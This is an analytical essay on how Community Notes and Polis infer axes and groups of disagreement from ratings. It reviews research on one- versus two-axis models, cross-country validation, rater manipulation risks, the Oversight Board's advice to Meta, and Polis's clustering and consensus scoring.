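Andreou and Sirivianos tested the shortcut on data with no pattern of disagreement to find. They kept each rater's list of notes but shuffled the ratings at random across all rater-note pairs, which removed any link between who rated a note and what they thought of it. A two-axis model fitted to the shuffled data predicted hidden ratings no better than a model with no axes, yet its two axes split the variance 50 to 50.

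The shares have to add up to 100%, so a second axis gets a share even if it reflects no real disagreement. When the program has only noise to fit, no direction stands out and the shares come out equal. The shares are also misleading in the three-axis fit to the real July data. They were 36.1%, 33.0% and 30.9%, which would suggest three disagreements of nearly equal importance, but the third axis barely improved prediction.

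### Predicting ratings on COVID and Ukraine

The hidden-ratings test shows that two numbers per rater predict ratings better than one, but not that the second number measures a general outlook. It might only reflect that some people like notes about vaccines, in which case it wouldn't help predict how those people judge notes on other topics.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether raters' positions on the two axes help predict their ratings on new topics. They removed all notes about COVID or Ukraine, the two topics furthest out on the second axis, and estimated every rater's two positions from 45.9 million ratings on eight other topics. Holding those positions fixed, they used half of the ratings on each removed topic to estimate the notes' positions and tried to predict the other half. The raters' positions could improve these predictions only if the way people judged notes on, for example,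 guns and elections carried over to notes on vaccines.

| Topic left out | Error with no axis | With the first axis | With both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

The second axis cut the remaining error by about a fifth on both topics, much more than the 6% across all notes. When the researchers shuffled the second-axis positions among the raters, the gain vanished and the predictions became slightly worse. The gain also can't come from merely identifying contentious notes, because knowing that a note is controversial isn't enough to predict which people will like it.

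This is the strongest result in the study. It also confirms a concern about the 2022 decision, that an average over all ratings could hide a large effect on a few notes. COVID and Ukraine notes make up less than 4% of the collection by Andreou and Sirivianos's keyword count.

The test supports the claim that people have at least two stable tendencies as raters, but it doesn't establish that the axis that carried over is the second axis of the main fit. The first axis in the transfer fit correlates at 0.63 with the first axis in the main fit, while the second correlates weakly with both main axes (about 0.26 in absolute value for each). The ratings in the transfer fit spread almost equally in every direction, so the placement of its two axes was close to arbitrary. For the same reason, how the table divides the improvement between the first and second axes deserves less weight than the improvement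 from using both.

### Where the topics fall on the map

A two-axis model does not determine the direction of its axes, because rotating all the raters and notes together by any angle leaves every prediction unchanged. Andreou and Sirivianos choose the directions by convention. Their first axis runs in the direction in which the notes are most spread out, and their second is perpendicular to it.

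They describe the second axis as largely independent of the first, but much of that independence follows from the convention, which makes the note positions on the two axes orthogonal. The independence therefore can't show whether left–right politics and trust in institutions are unrelated among people. In the earlier example of correlated divides, with groups of 40, 10, 10 and 40 and equal numbers of political and trust notes, the first axis would be the diagonal and the second would separate the two small groups from each other, so neither axis would be purely about politics or purely about trust.

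The directions are at least precise. When Andreou and Sirivianos resampled the notes 400 times, the main axis typically moved by about a seventh of a degree. They also used keywords to assign 21% of the notes to ten topics. The signs in the table are arbitrary, and a topic's average can be near zero because its notes lie far from zero on both sides and cancel out.

| Topic | Average position, first axis | Average distance from zero, first axis | Average position, second axis | Share published |
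|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | −0.003 | 0.267 | −0.046 | 27.2% |
| Crypto | −0.015 | 0.253 | −0.024 | 22.2% |
| AI and technology | +0.030 | 0.284 | −0.056 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | +0.077 | 0.307 | −0.195 | 12.6% |
| Guns | −0.065 | 0.431 | −0.034 | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | +0.212 | 0.438 | −0.194 | 9.0% |
| Climate | +0.127 | 0.483 | −0.086 | 8.7% |
| Elections | −0.002 | 0.495 | −0.047 | 7.4% |
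| Immigration | +0.039 | 0.530 | −0.025 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | −0.094 | 0.403 | −0.091 | 6.3% |

Immigration notes lie furthest out on the first axis and close to zero on the second. COVID and Ukraine notes lie furthest out on the second. Andreou and Sirivianos take this as a sign that the second axis measures trust in institutions, because arguments about vaccines and the war in Ukraine are partly about whether to believe official sources. That is a reasonable guess from the order of ten topics, but they had no direct measure of trust.

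The way a topic's notes spread out is more informative than their average position. If ratings had only one dimension plus noise, the notes on every topic would spread out along the first axis, as those on immigration, elections and guns do. But notes on Ukraine lie along a line at 43 degrees to that axis, and notes on Israel and Gaza lie along one at 49 degrees. Raters therefore divide somewhat differently over Gaza than over immigration. The keywords are mainly English, so the map describes English-language arguments better than others.

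### Which notes X publishes

Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% of notes that divided raters least on the first axis and sorted them by how strongly they divided raters on the second. They then checked how many of them X had published.

| Minimum number of ratings | Published, fifth nearest zero on the second axis | Published, fifth furthest from zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% |
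| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% |

The minimum number of ratings matters because notes far out on the second axis get about half as many ratings, and X rarely publishes a note that few people have rated. The ratio between the two groups is 17 to 1 with no minimum and about 6 to 1 among notes with at least 100 ratings. The second comparison is still imperfect because publication brings a note more readers and therefore more ratings, so a minimum favours notes that X has already published.

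Adding a second axis to X's model would not get these notes published under X's current rule, because notes this far out also had low intercepts in the two-axis fit. X's cap on the note factor doesn't seem to explain their rejection either, since they have smaller one-axis factors than most notes.

Part of the pattern is arithmetic. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so a note that trusting people rate high and distrusting people rate low can't average close to 1. Any real divide will produce low intercepts for the notes that split people along it. The fall from 71.5% to 11.7% shows that second-axis disagreement is strong enough to keep notes off the site, but not whether those notes deserved publication.

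A topic can also lie far out on the second axis without having fewer of its notes published. Ukraine notes are on average as far out as those on any topic, yet X publishes 12.6% of them, compared with 10.85% of all notes. Immigration notes hardly involve the second axis, and X publishes 6.7% of them. Differences in publication rates between topics seem to follow the first axis more closely. X publishes only 0.45% of notes that divide people on the first axis but not the second.

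The 11.7% that X did publish may be the more worrying group. If lopsided sets of raters often inflate one-axis intercepts, many of these published notes should have raters mostly from one side of the second axis. The publication rates alone can't show whether they do. They also don't settle whether a better rule should require agreement on both axes, which would be stricter than the present rule, or on either, which would be looser.

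### What a low intercept can and cannot mean

An intercept is also less objective than it looks. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, proved that ratings alone can't determine which position on an axis is neutral. Subtract any constant γ from every rater's position, and add γ times each note's factor to that note's intercept:

$$u' = u - \gamma, \qquad q' = q + \gamma v$$

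Here *u* is a rater's position, *v* is a note's factor and *q* is the note's intercept. The two changes cancel out, so every predicted rating stays the same, but the ranking of notes by intercept can change.

The agency note from the earlier example shows what this does on the trust axis. It had an intercept of 0.5 and a trust position of 0.5, with trusting raters at +1 and distrusting raters at −1. If the zero point moves 0.4 towards the trusting side, trusting raters are at 0.6 and distrusting raters at −1.4. The note's intercept rises to 0.7, while its predicted ratings remain 1 from trusting raters and 0 from distrusting ones. The unclear note, with a position of zero, keeps its intercept of 0.5. The two notes' intercepts were equal and now differ by 0.2, although no rating has changed.

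In practice, the penalties determine the zero point. For a one-axis model, under simplifying assumptions, Gamba and colleagues show that this point lies somewhere between true neutrality and the average rater. If the average rater leans to one side, the resulting measure of quality does too. This result applies only to one axis, but in a larger model each axis has its own ambiguous zero point. The low two-axis intercepts of the unpublished notes therefore depend on a second zero point that nobody chose deliberately. Adding a second axis removes the error caused by lopsided sets of raters, but it doesn't establish who counts as neutral on trust.

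### Other refits, and the missing data

Elon Musk, X's owner, said that the Community Notes algorithm gives each user a multidimensional position "because things are more complicated than simply right or left". A contributor disputed this in a note of December 2023, pointing out that the published code supported only one dimension. The note is in the Birdwatch Archive (2023), a public collection of notes. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, every model in X's pipeline still used a single axis in 2026, including the separate models for particular topics and groups.

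Other researchers have fitted many more axes without testing how many they needed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) used 200 factors for each rater and note, fitted to 34.6 million ratings, to measure how similar pairs of raters were. The model had more than four parameters for every rating, so it could easily fit noise. The researchers said they cared more about capturing nuances between raters than about preventing overfitting. That choice is defensible for their purpose, but it means their model isn't evidence that raters disagree along more than one axis.

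The case for exactly two axes therefore rests mainly on one preprint, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a rebuttal yet. Andreou and Sirivianos did check that their version of the model behaves like X's. They used an earlier one-axis fit to compare published notes with notes that X had rated "not helpful". In 99.3% of pairs with one note from each group, the published note had the higher estimated intercept. That supports their estimates of the intercept, but X doesn't release its own note factors, so nobody outside the company can check the map in the same way.

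Other researchers can repeat the comparison of models with zero to three axes on X's current data release, and Andreou and Sirivianos have posted their code and results. Repeating the fit to 212.9 million ratings would require a saved copy of the June file, which X no longer provides.

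## What does the learned axis measure?

Community Notes has no record of anybody's politics, so the axis it learns may or may not be political. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), an opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content moderation, includes a technical expert's example of how this could go wrong. In a country with a prominent liberal–conservative divide, contributors might still rate notes according to whether the post contains a meme or supports a particular soccer star. The program would then learn a meme axis or a soccer axis and require agreement between fans and non-fans. On the liberal–conservative divide, it would work as a majority vote.

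Twitter's survey of 2021 and 2022 made this look unlikely in the United States, where notes chosen with the axis appealed to supporters of both parties. Meta and X also want the method to work in countries with quite different politics.

### Comparing the axis with whom people follow

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the axis in 13 countries in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026). The 13-country study mentioned above, *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, is an early version of this paper, so the two titles are one piece of evidence. They took the 1.88 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by 1 March 2025, dropped rarely rated notes and occasional raters, and refitted the basic one-axis model.

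They then needed a measure of politics that owed nothing to note ratings. They collected the followers of members of parliament in 23 countries and assumed that people tend to follow politicians close to their own views:

$$P(i \text{ follows } j) = \text{logistic}\left(\alpha_i + \beta_j - \gamma \lVert \varphi_i - \varphi_j \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ reflects how many accounts person *i* follows, $\beta_j$ reflects how popular politician *j* is, and $\varphi_i$ and $\varphi_j$ are their positions on a map that can have several dimensions. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and $\gamma$ sets how fast that probability falls as the distance between the two positions grows. The direction that best explains who follows whom is the country's main divide on X.

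Bouchaud and Ramaciotti named that direction using the Global Party Survey, in which experts score political parties on many scales. They used the parties' scores to convert each account's position on the map into a Left–Right score and an Anti-Elite score, which measures criticism of elites and institutions.

X doesn't reveal which account a rater uses, so raters' positions on the two maps can't be compared directly. The study instead compared each note's factor with the politics of the person who wrote the post it appears under. Left-wing and right-wing raters each tend to approve of notes that correct posts from the other side. If the axis is political, a post author's politics should therefore predict whether the notes under the post have positive or negative factors.

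In the United States, the learned axis tracks the left–right divide. About 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress have factors on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on posts by Democrats have factors on the other. In a separate check, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti averaged the positions of the contributors who had cited each of 109 American news outlets in their notes. These averages correlated at 0.74 with the outlets' left–right ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that assesses media bias.

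The comparison across countries uses the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the political measure correctly orders two randomly chosen accounts, one whose notes mostly have positive factors and one whose notes mostly have negative factors. A measure unrelated to the axis would get 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1.

The AUC on each country's main divide averaged 0.808, ranging from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland. The supplement's country table differs slightly from these figures and puts Argentina at the top. Most of its entries have a margin of ±0.01 to ±0.04, so small differences between countries mean little.

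| Country | Main divide | Left–Right | Anti-Elite | Both scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.863 | 0.682 | 0.860 | 0.863 |
| Poland | 0.850 | 0.838 | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| Spain | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.855 |
| Germany | 0.840 | 0.817 | 0.772 | 0.852 |
| Canada | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.832 | 0.842 |
| Brazil | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.552 | 0.767 |
| Australia | 0.825 | 0.809 | 0.806 | 0.824 |
| United States | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
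| Mexico | 0.818 | 0.758 | 0.814 | 0.822 |
| United Kingdom | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.793 |
| France | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.816 |
| Japan | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.715 | 0.757 |
| Israel | 0.729 | 0.624 | 0.719 | 0.718 |

An average of 0.808 is a clear but loose match. If the positions of the two sets of accounts followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would be about 1.2 standard deviations apart, and the best single cut-off would classify 73% of accounts correctly. Some of the looseness must be measurement error, because whom people follow is only a rough guide to their views, and someone on the left can post a claim that the right defends. The match is much closer for members of Congress, whose side is not in doubt.

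### Left–right in France, anti-elite in Argentina

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the axis usually resembles left and right but sometimes also reflects attitudes to elites, and they single out Japan and Brazil. Their table supports those two examples only weakly. In Brazil, adding the Anti-Elite score to the Left–Right score raises the AUC from 0.726 to 0.767, but the Anti-Elite score alone is barely better than chance. In Japan, the Anti-Elite score does fairly well alone but adds nothing to the Left–Right score. Argentina is a much clearer example, because the Anti-Elite score predicts the sign of the factors far better there than the Left–Right score does. In France, the Left–Right score is the better predictor.

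Brazil is also unusual in that the main divide predicts the sign at 0.831, well above the 0.767 for the two named scales together. These scales therefore describe only part of what the axis captures there.

In the United States all four figures are identical, probably because the country has only two major parties. Two parties give only two points on the map, so any scales based on them run along the same line. The American result therefore can't show whether the axis reflects left and right or trust in elites.

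Even "left" and "right" don't mean the same thing everywhere. The survey's Left–Right scale is mostly about economics. In Poland, accounts whose profiles suggest they are right-wing score on the left, because Law and Justice, a large right-wing party, supports several left-wing economic policies. This doesn't affect the AUC, since the direction of the axis is arbitrary.

In all 13 countries, notes on right-wing posts tend to have negative factors on the Community Notes axis, although the formula doesn't require the Spanish and Japanese right to be on the same side. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to people who rate notes from several countries and so connect the national divides. About 60% of people who had rated a Japanese note had also rated an American one, while only 7% of those who had rated an American note had rated a Japanese one. The basic model gives each of these raters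 a single position for both domestic and American notes, so anyone who takes sides differently on the two gets a compromise between them.

### Why the axis on X is political

By Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's count, political posts attract 76.6% of all ratings on X, so one would expect a political axis from such data. If contributors on Instagram mostly rate notes about celebrities and health products, the same program could learn a different axis there.

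Elections are another test of whether the learned axis is political, because they should make agreement across a political axis harder. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at notes from one month before to one week after each of four elections.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
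| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The gap is in the expected direction in all four countries. In the United States, X published 39% of notes on scams. The gap could also have other causes, since election notes probably contain more opinion than notes on scams.

The validation covers only part of Community Notes. An account enters the comparison only if it follows at least three members of a country's parliament and writes in one of that country's national languages. The 13 national samples together contain about 462,000 notes, at most a quarter of the total, and these notes are on posts by people who are interested in politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also couldn't identify who wrote the deleted posts. By the time of the study, people had deleted a third of the posts with published notes, compared with 15% of other posts with notes. Published notes, which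 bridged best, are therefore missing from the validation more often than other notes.

### A correct axis can still leave things out

In their 13-country study, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the axis matches the main political divide. A model can capture that divide and still miss others completely, so the result does not show that a single axis is enough.

On the earlier invented platform with 60 political notes and 40 trust notes, the program learns a left–right axis. A rater's politics perfectly predicts which side of the axis they are on, and their trust doesn't predict it at all, even though trust decided every rating on the 40 trust notes. A validation study would correctly find that the axis is political, but it would miss the divide over trust because the model has no second axis to compare with raters' trust.

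The same reasoning applies to the last column of the country table. Across the 13 countries, the two scales together predict the sign of the factors with an average AUC of 0.813, compared with 0.808 for the main divide alone. This small gain doesn't show that trust in elites is unimportant for ratings, because the scales are predicting the output of a one-axis model. If that model left trust out, a measure of trust can't improve the prediction. A better test is whether adding a second axis improves predictions of hidden ratings, which it did.

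Andreou and Sirivianos also measured how the one-axis factors relate to the positions in their two-axis fit. They used the distance of each note from zero and ignored the side:

$$|g| = 0.046 + 0.791\,|f_1| + 0.185\,|f_2|$$

Here *g* is the factor in the one-axis fit, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the note's positions on the two axes. The single axis mostly follows the first axis, with a small contribution from the second. But the equation accounts for only 30% of the variation in |*g*|. Some of that shortfall arises because the equation ignores signs, and positions on the two axes can reinforce or cancel each other. Even so, the single axis is not necessarily an exact copy of the first axis in a larger model.

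Andreou and Sirivianos cite the Anti-Elite result in support of their view that the second axis measures trust in institutions. They argue that if the one-axis model combines two divides into one number, that number should correlate with attitudes to elites. That is reasonable, but the correlation would also appear without a second divide if a country's anti-elite parties all happened to be on the same side of its main divide.

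### Strictness that looks like disagreement

A rater's position on the axis summarizes their rating habits, which can differ from other people's for reasons unrelated to values. The model has a separate term for leniency, but it accounts only for strictness that applies equally to everything a person rates.

Suppose half of all notes cite a source and half don't. Careful raters approve of 90% of the sourced notes and 10% of the unsourced ones, while casual raters approve of 60% and 40%, respectively. Both groups approve of half the notes overall, so the model treats them as equally lenient. With the penalties at zero, it can reproduce all four percentages if careful raters are at +1 and casual raters at −1. Sourced notes then get an intercept 0.25 above the baseline and a factor of 0.15, and unsourced notes get an intercept 0.25 below the baseline and a factor of −0.15.

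The program has placed careful and casual raters at opposite ends of an axis, even though they agree about which notes are better and differ only in how much they care. If the program learned such an axis instead of the political one, X would require approval from both people who check sources and people who don't, which seems a poor form of bridging.

Andreou and Sirivianos checked for two explanations of this kind on their second axis. One was leniency, and the other was a curved relationship with the first axis, in which the second axis separates people in the political centre from people at both extremes. That could happen if people like notes close to their own views and reject notes that are far away in either direction. Centrists would then like a centrist note and people at both extremes would reject it, and the model might use a second axis to fit this pattern even if people disagreed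 only about politics.

Among raters with at least 50 ratings, positions on the second axis correlated at −0.23 with leniency and at 0.26 with the square of the first-axis position. Together they explained 9.6% of the variation in raters' second-axis positions. For notes with at least 50 ratings, the figure was 1.8%. So most of the second axis isn't leniency or a bent version of the first axis, at least in these simple forms. The true share could be somewhat higher than 9.6%, because part of the variation in estimated positions is noise. The check also doesn't cover the careful and casual raters in the example, who have the same average leniency.

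### Language, topics and activity

X assigns raters to modelling groups by region, country or language. Andreou and Sirivianos found that, among raters with at least 50 ratings, these groups explain 7.1% of the variation on the second axis and 3.9% on the first. Part of what they call institutional trust may therefore be a difference between places or languages.

Their figures for notes in Greek script also support this. On average, Greek notes are closer to zero than other notes on the first axis (0.279 against 0.388) but farther from zero on the second (0.458 against 0.307). Greeks may well disagree more about institutions than about left and right. Or Greek raters may have different habits, which the program records on whichever axis can fit them. The Oversight Board notes that even the "helpful" button can mean something different in translation. The data include only 1,921 Greek notes,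 so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. X's groups may also be too coarse to capture such differences, since 1,885 of those notes have no group label.

Language could cause a more basic problem if two communities never rated each other's notes. The program would then fit a separate axis to each but put both sets of numbers in the same column, even though +1 in one language would have no connection with +1 in the other. The shared orientation in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 13 countries suggests that enough people there rate across borders to prevent this, but smaller languages have fewer such people.

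People also choose what to rate. Someone who rates only notes about Gaza gets a position that summarises their views on Gaza, and the model then uses that position to account for their rating of a note about taxes. This makes it harder to tell a general outlook from an interest in a particular topic. For example, Andreou and Sirivianos found that people write notes that lean their own way, and that the positions of author and note had a correlation of 0.54 on the first axis and 0.36 on the second. They acknowledge that part of this correlation may arise because people write and rate notes on the same subjects. But positions can't reflect only topic exposure, since raters' positions from eight other topics helped predict their ratings on COVID and Ukraine.

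The distribution of people along the axis also depends on how much they rate. Andreou and Sirivianos found two camps on the first axis, but these merge into a single mass around zero when the analysis includes people with fewer than 50 ratings, who make up about 44% of all raters. They attribute this to regularisation, which affects people with few ratings most.

If they are right, a position near zero often means the person is new. A committed partisan who has rated twelve notes can end up next to a moderate who has rated thousands. As with Note C in the first example, approval from raters near zero raises a note's intercept much more than approval from raters at one end. Many partisan newcomers could therefore make a one-sided note look good on its merits. Requiring at least ten ratings reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

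### Conformity and coordination

The programme's rules give people a reason to rate notes according to the verdict they expect rather than their own opinion. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, contributors may write notes only after they have rated at least five notes in line with the verdicts those notes later received. The 2022 algorithm's filter on early ratings, which affected whose ratings counted, likewise favoured people who had matched the provisional verdicts.

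*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that moderation by consensus pressures raters with minority views to move towards the majority. Andreou and Sirivianos summarise its proposal as weighting raters by their demonstrated reliability instead of by how often they agree with others.

Such pressure would change the axis as well as individual ratings. Suppose that the approval rates of two groups differ by 60 percentage points on some set of notes, and that members of the smaller group then hide half of their disagreement. The gap in the ratings falls to 30 points, and because the fit depends on the square of the gap, the divide keeps only a quarter of its former weight. The axis may then represent a different divide, even though nobody has changed their mind. If so, the model would stop requiring agreement across the divide on which people felt unable to speak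 freely.

It is unclear how strong the pressure is in practice. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 85% of the notes meant for publication never received a verdict, so ratings on those notes can't help or hurt a rater's record. But the raters who care most about their record are probably the ones who want to write notes, and the busiest 10% of authors wrote 57.6% of all notes.

Coordinated groups can deliberately distort the axis. In the first example, all 80 Blues and none of the 20 Greens approve of Note A. Twenty Blue activists could each open a second account and spend some months rating notes as Greens do. The program would place these accounts on the Green side because it uses only their ratings. If they then all approved of Note A, its approval on the Green side would rise from zero to 50%. Suppressing a note takes less preparation, because the members of a group can make it look divisive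 by all rejecting it.

*Community Notes Are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the system in simulations. Andreou and Sirivianos report that the simulated algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and was very sensitive to biased raters, and that small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared. The Oversight Board, quoting what appears to be the same research, says that "a small minority (5-20%) of bad raters" can suppress notes they target.

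A simulation can show that an attack would work under certain assumptions, but not how often anyone tries it. Meta told the Board that it monitors contributors for signs of gaming and has so far found none. Recruiting five per cent of all raters would take a large conspiracy on X, which has about a million contributors, but a small one in a country where only a few hundred people rate notes.

### The Oversight Board's advice to Meta

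In November 2025 the Oversight Board agreed to advise Meta on which countries to leave out when it expands Community Notes beyond the United States. The Board published its opinion on 26 March 2026. Meta doesn't have to follow the advice (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*).

The Board argues in its opinion that in some countries, politics, ethnicity, religion, language and caste combine to divide people, so the divisions that drive violence don't fit on a single axis. Meta built its system on X's open-source algorithm, and the Board had seen no sign that Meta's version treats disagreement differently. In these countries, the program may find agreement across a line that has little to do with the real conflict. For example, two large groups that oppose each other politically may share a prejudice against a minority. Both would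 approve of a note that appeals to this prejudice, so the prejudice itself would be the "bridge" between them.

The invented numbers from the earlier examples show how this could happen. Of 100 raters, 90 belong to the majority and 10 to a minority, and both groups split evenly between left and right. A note that smears the minority gets approval from 80% of the majority and from nobody in the minority, so 36 of the 50 raters on each side approve. The left–right model gives the note an intercept of 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 of the plain note about an old photograph. A model with a second axis between majority and minority would give it 0.40.

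The program's one axis is also unlikely to match the majority–minority divide. For a given gap in approval rates, the error that an axis removes on each note is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the share of raters on one side. This product is 0.25 for two equal camps and 0.09 for a 90:10 split, so notes about the minority would have to be nearly three times as common as equally divisive political notes before the axis matched the majority–minority divide instead. If members of the minority have poor internet access and make up only 3% of raters, the notes would have to be more than eight times as common. A one-axis model therefore tends to miss groups that are too small to protect themselves by voting.

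The Board recommends "extreme caution" in countries with several overlapping divides, but it doesn't want Meta to introduce notes at all in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. Meta could eventually introduce notes in the divided countries, but the Board wants it to start in places similar to those where it already has data, and to test how the system performs before expanding. Experts on bridging algorithms told the Board that a model with several axes is technically possible, and the Board accepts that such a model could reduce the risk.

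Some of the experts the Board consulted defended the single axis, arguing that the algorithm was never supposed to represent every political disagreement. In their view, it looks for limited areas of agreement, and the notes it finds can be useful even in a society with many divides. This argument holds up well for notes on scams and doctored photographs, but not for the smear in the example, where the agreement that gets it published is the problem.

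The Board had little direct evidence that this happens, but considered the risk plausible enough to investigate. A consortium of South Asian organisations gave it some examples from X of notes in India that favoured the majority, though the Board says it is difficult to know how far these examples generalise. Meta's own programme could provide little evidence either way, because it had published only about 900 notes in its first six months, according to Jahangir.

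Meta replied on its page about the opinion, *Community Notes PAO* (last updated on 5 June 2026), that it was implementing the Board's recommendation "in part". It promised to consider the Board's criteria and keep the Board informed about its plans, and said it might draw up a risk matrix for deciding which countries to include. The reply doesn't mention the single axis. Meta's original request came closest, by listing as a possible criterion whether a country can produce the kind of disagreement that the algorithm needs. That criterion would identify countries where the program measures too little disagreement, but not those where it measures the wrong disagreement.

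### The countries missing from the evidence

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the axis matches the main divide in all 13 countries they tested. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Board's warning, because their sample contains few of the kind of countries the Board is worried about.

They began with 23 countries and kept those with at least a thousand suitable accounts on whose posts people had proposed notes. That removed Nigeria and South Africa, where ethnicity and language matter a lot in politics, and Belgium and Switzerland, which have several official languages. The other countries removed were Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and New Zealand. India was not among the 23, although it is one of the ten countries with the most notes.

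The method also depends on political parties. Where parties represent ethnic or religious groups, the main divide on the map could well be ethnic or religious, and the comparison would still work. But a prejudice that all large parties share wouldn't show up on a map of their followers.

Israel has the weakest match in the sample, and its politics involve religion, ethnicity and national conflict as well as left and right. That fits the Board's concern. However, Japan has nearly the same score without comparable divisions, while Canada and Spain, which both have strong linguistic and regional divides, are near the top. A high score there means the axis captures the main national divide, but we can't infer from it whether a note about Quebec or Catalonia needs approval from both language communities.

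Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes that X had published with notes that it hadn't, and looked for words that were unusually rare in the published ones. For India, these included "Muslim", "Hindu", "Modi", "Gandhi" and "Congress". Indian notes about religion and party politics thus seem to often go unpublished because raters disagree about them, which is some reassurance against the worst case. But because the comparison only counts words, it can't show whether the few notes about Muslims that X did publish were fair to them. The list also includes no word for caste.

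## How stable are the groups and axes inferred from votes?

If the sides that a bridging algorithm infers from votes are unstable, a statement can count as common ground one day and as partisan the next, even though nobody has changed their mind. The problem is easiest to see in Polis, because it puts each participant in one of a few groups.

### How Polis forms its groups

An organiser poses a question, participants reply with short statements, and other participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on those statements one at a time. According to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the program records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It drops anyone with fewer than seven votes and fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.

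The program then uses principal component analysis to reduce each person's row to two numbers. This standard method finds the direction in which people's votes differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. The two numbers place each person on a map where people who vote alike are close together. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* explains that the map's axes do not represent any particular statement or variable.

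Filling in missing votes with averages makes people who voted on few statements look like moderates. Polis partly corrects for this by multiplying each person's position by √(C/C_p), where C is the number of statements and C_p is the number the person voted on. Suppose someone who voted on all 100 statements would be at 1 on an axis. If they had voted on only ten of those statements, picked at random, their position would average 0.1, and the correction would raise that to 0.32. Small and colleagues tried the full correction of C/C_p but found it too aggressive, because it extrapolates everything from a person's first few votes.

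Finally, the program sorts people into opinion groups by k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. To save computing time, the program first forms 100 small clusters, then merges them. It tries two, three, four and five groups and compares the results by their silhouette coefficient, which is high when people are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Polis changes the number of groups only after a new number scores best four times in a row, so that the display doesn't keep changing.

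Polis therefore models more than one dimension of disagreement. If a conversation had plenty of statements about both left–right politics and trust in institutions, the four combinations of views could appear in the four corners of the map, and Polis could find all four groups. But it does assume that a few groups can summarise opinion. Three cross-cutting divides produce eight combinations, and Polis allows at most five groups. It also always splits people into at least two groups, even if their opinions form one continuous cloud.

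The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, acknowledges that k-means is "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find", but values it for being predictable and easy to interpret. Ovadya and Thorburn treat the choice between separate groups and a continuous line as an open question whose answer may depend on context.

### The same votes can give different scores

Once it has the groups, Polis estimates how likely the members of each group are to agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates:

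$$P_g(s)=\frac{1+A_g(s)}{2+N_g(s)},\qquad \text{group-informed consensus}(s)=\prod_g P_g(s)$$

Here $A_g(s)$ is the number of people in group *g* who agreed with statement *s*, and $N_g(s)$ is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. The 1 and the 2 set the estimate to one half before anyone votes. Small and colleagues call the product "group-aware consensus". A low agreement rate in any group lowers the product, so a large group can't outvote a small one.

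How much protection this gives depends on which groups Polis has found. The earlier example had four equally large groups: left-wing trusting, left-wing distrusting, right-wing trusting and right-wing distrusting people. 95% of trusting people and 20% of distrusting people agree with statement S, whatever their politics. 58% of each group agrees with statement T. The scores below assume enough votes that the 1 and the 2 in the formula have a negligible effect.

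| Groups that Polis finds | Score of S | Score of T |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Trusting and distrusting | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| All four | 0.04 | 0.11 |

With left–right groups, S gets 57.5% agreement from each side and scores almost as high as T. If 97% of trusting people agreed with S instead of 95%, S would score higher. With groups based on trust, T's score is nearly twice that of S. So multiplying agreement rates doesn't correct for a divide that the groups miss, and neither does a one-axis intercept.

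T's score also falls from 0.34 to 0.11 when there are four groups instead of two, even though its support is the same in every group, because each extra group multiplies the score by another number below one. Taking the square root of a two-group score and the fourth root of a four-group score would fix that. T would then get 0.58 in every row, while S would get 0.58 with left–right groups and 0.44 with either of the others. The roots wouldn't change the ranking of statements within a conversation, but without them scores can't be compared between conversations with different numbers of groups, or within one conversation before and after its number of groups changes.

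### Two groups in the Uber conversation

Polis's best-known conversation took place in Taiwan in 2015, when the government was deciding how to regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part. After moderation and the seven-vote filter, 1,238 participants and 98 statements were left. Polis found two groups, one for Uber and one against it. The first axis captured 22% of the variance in the votes, and the second 6.2%.

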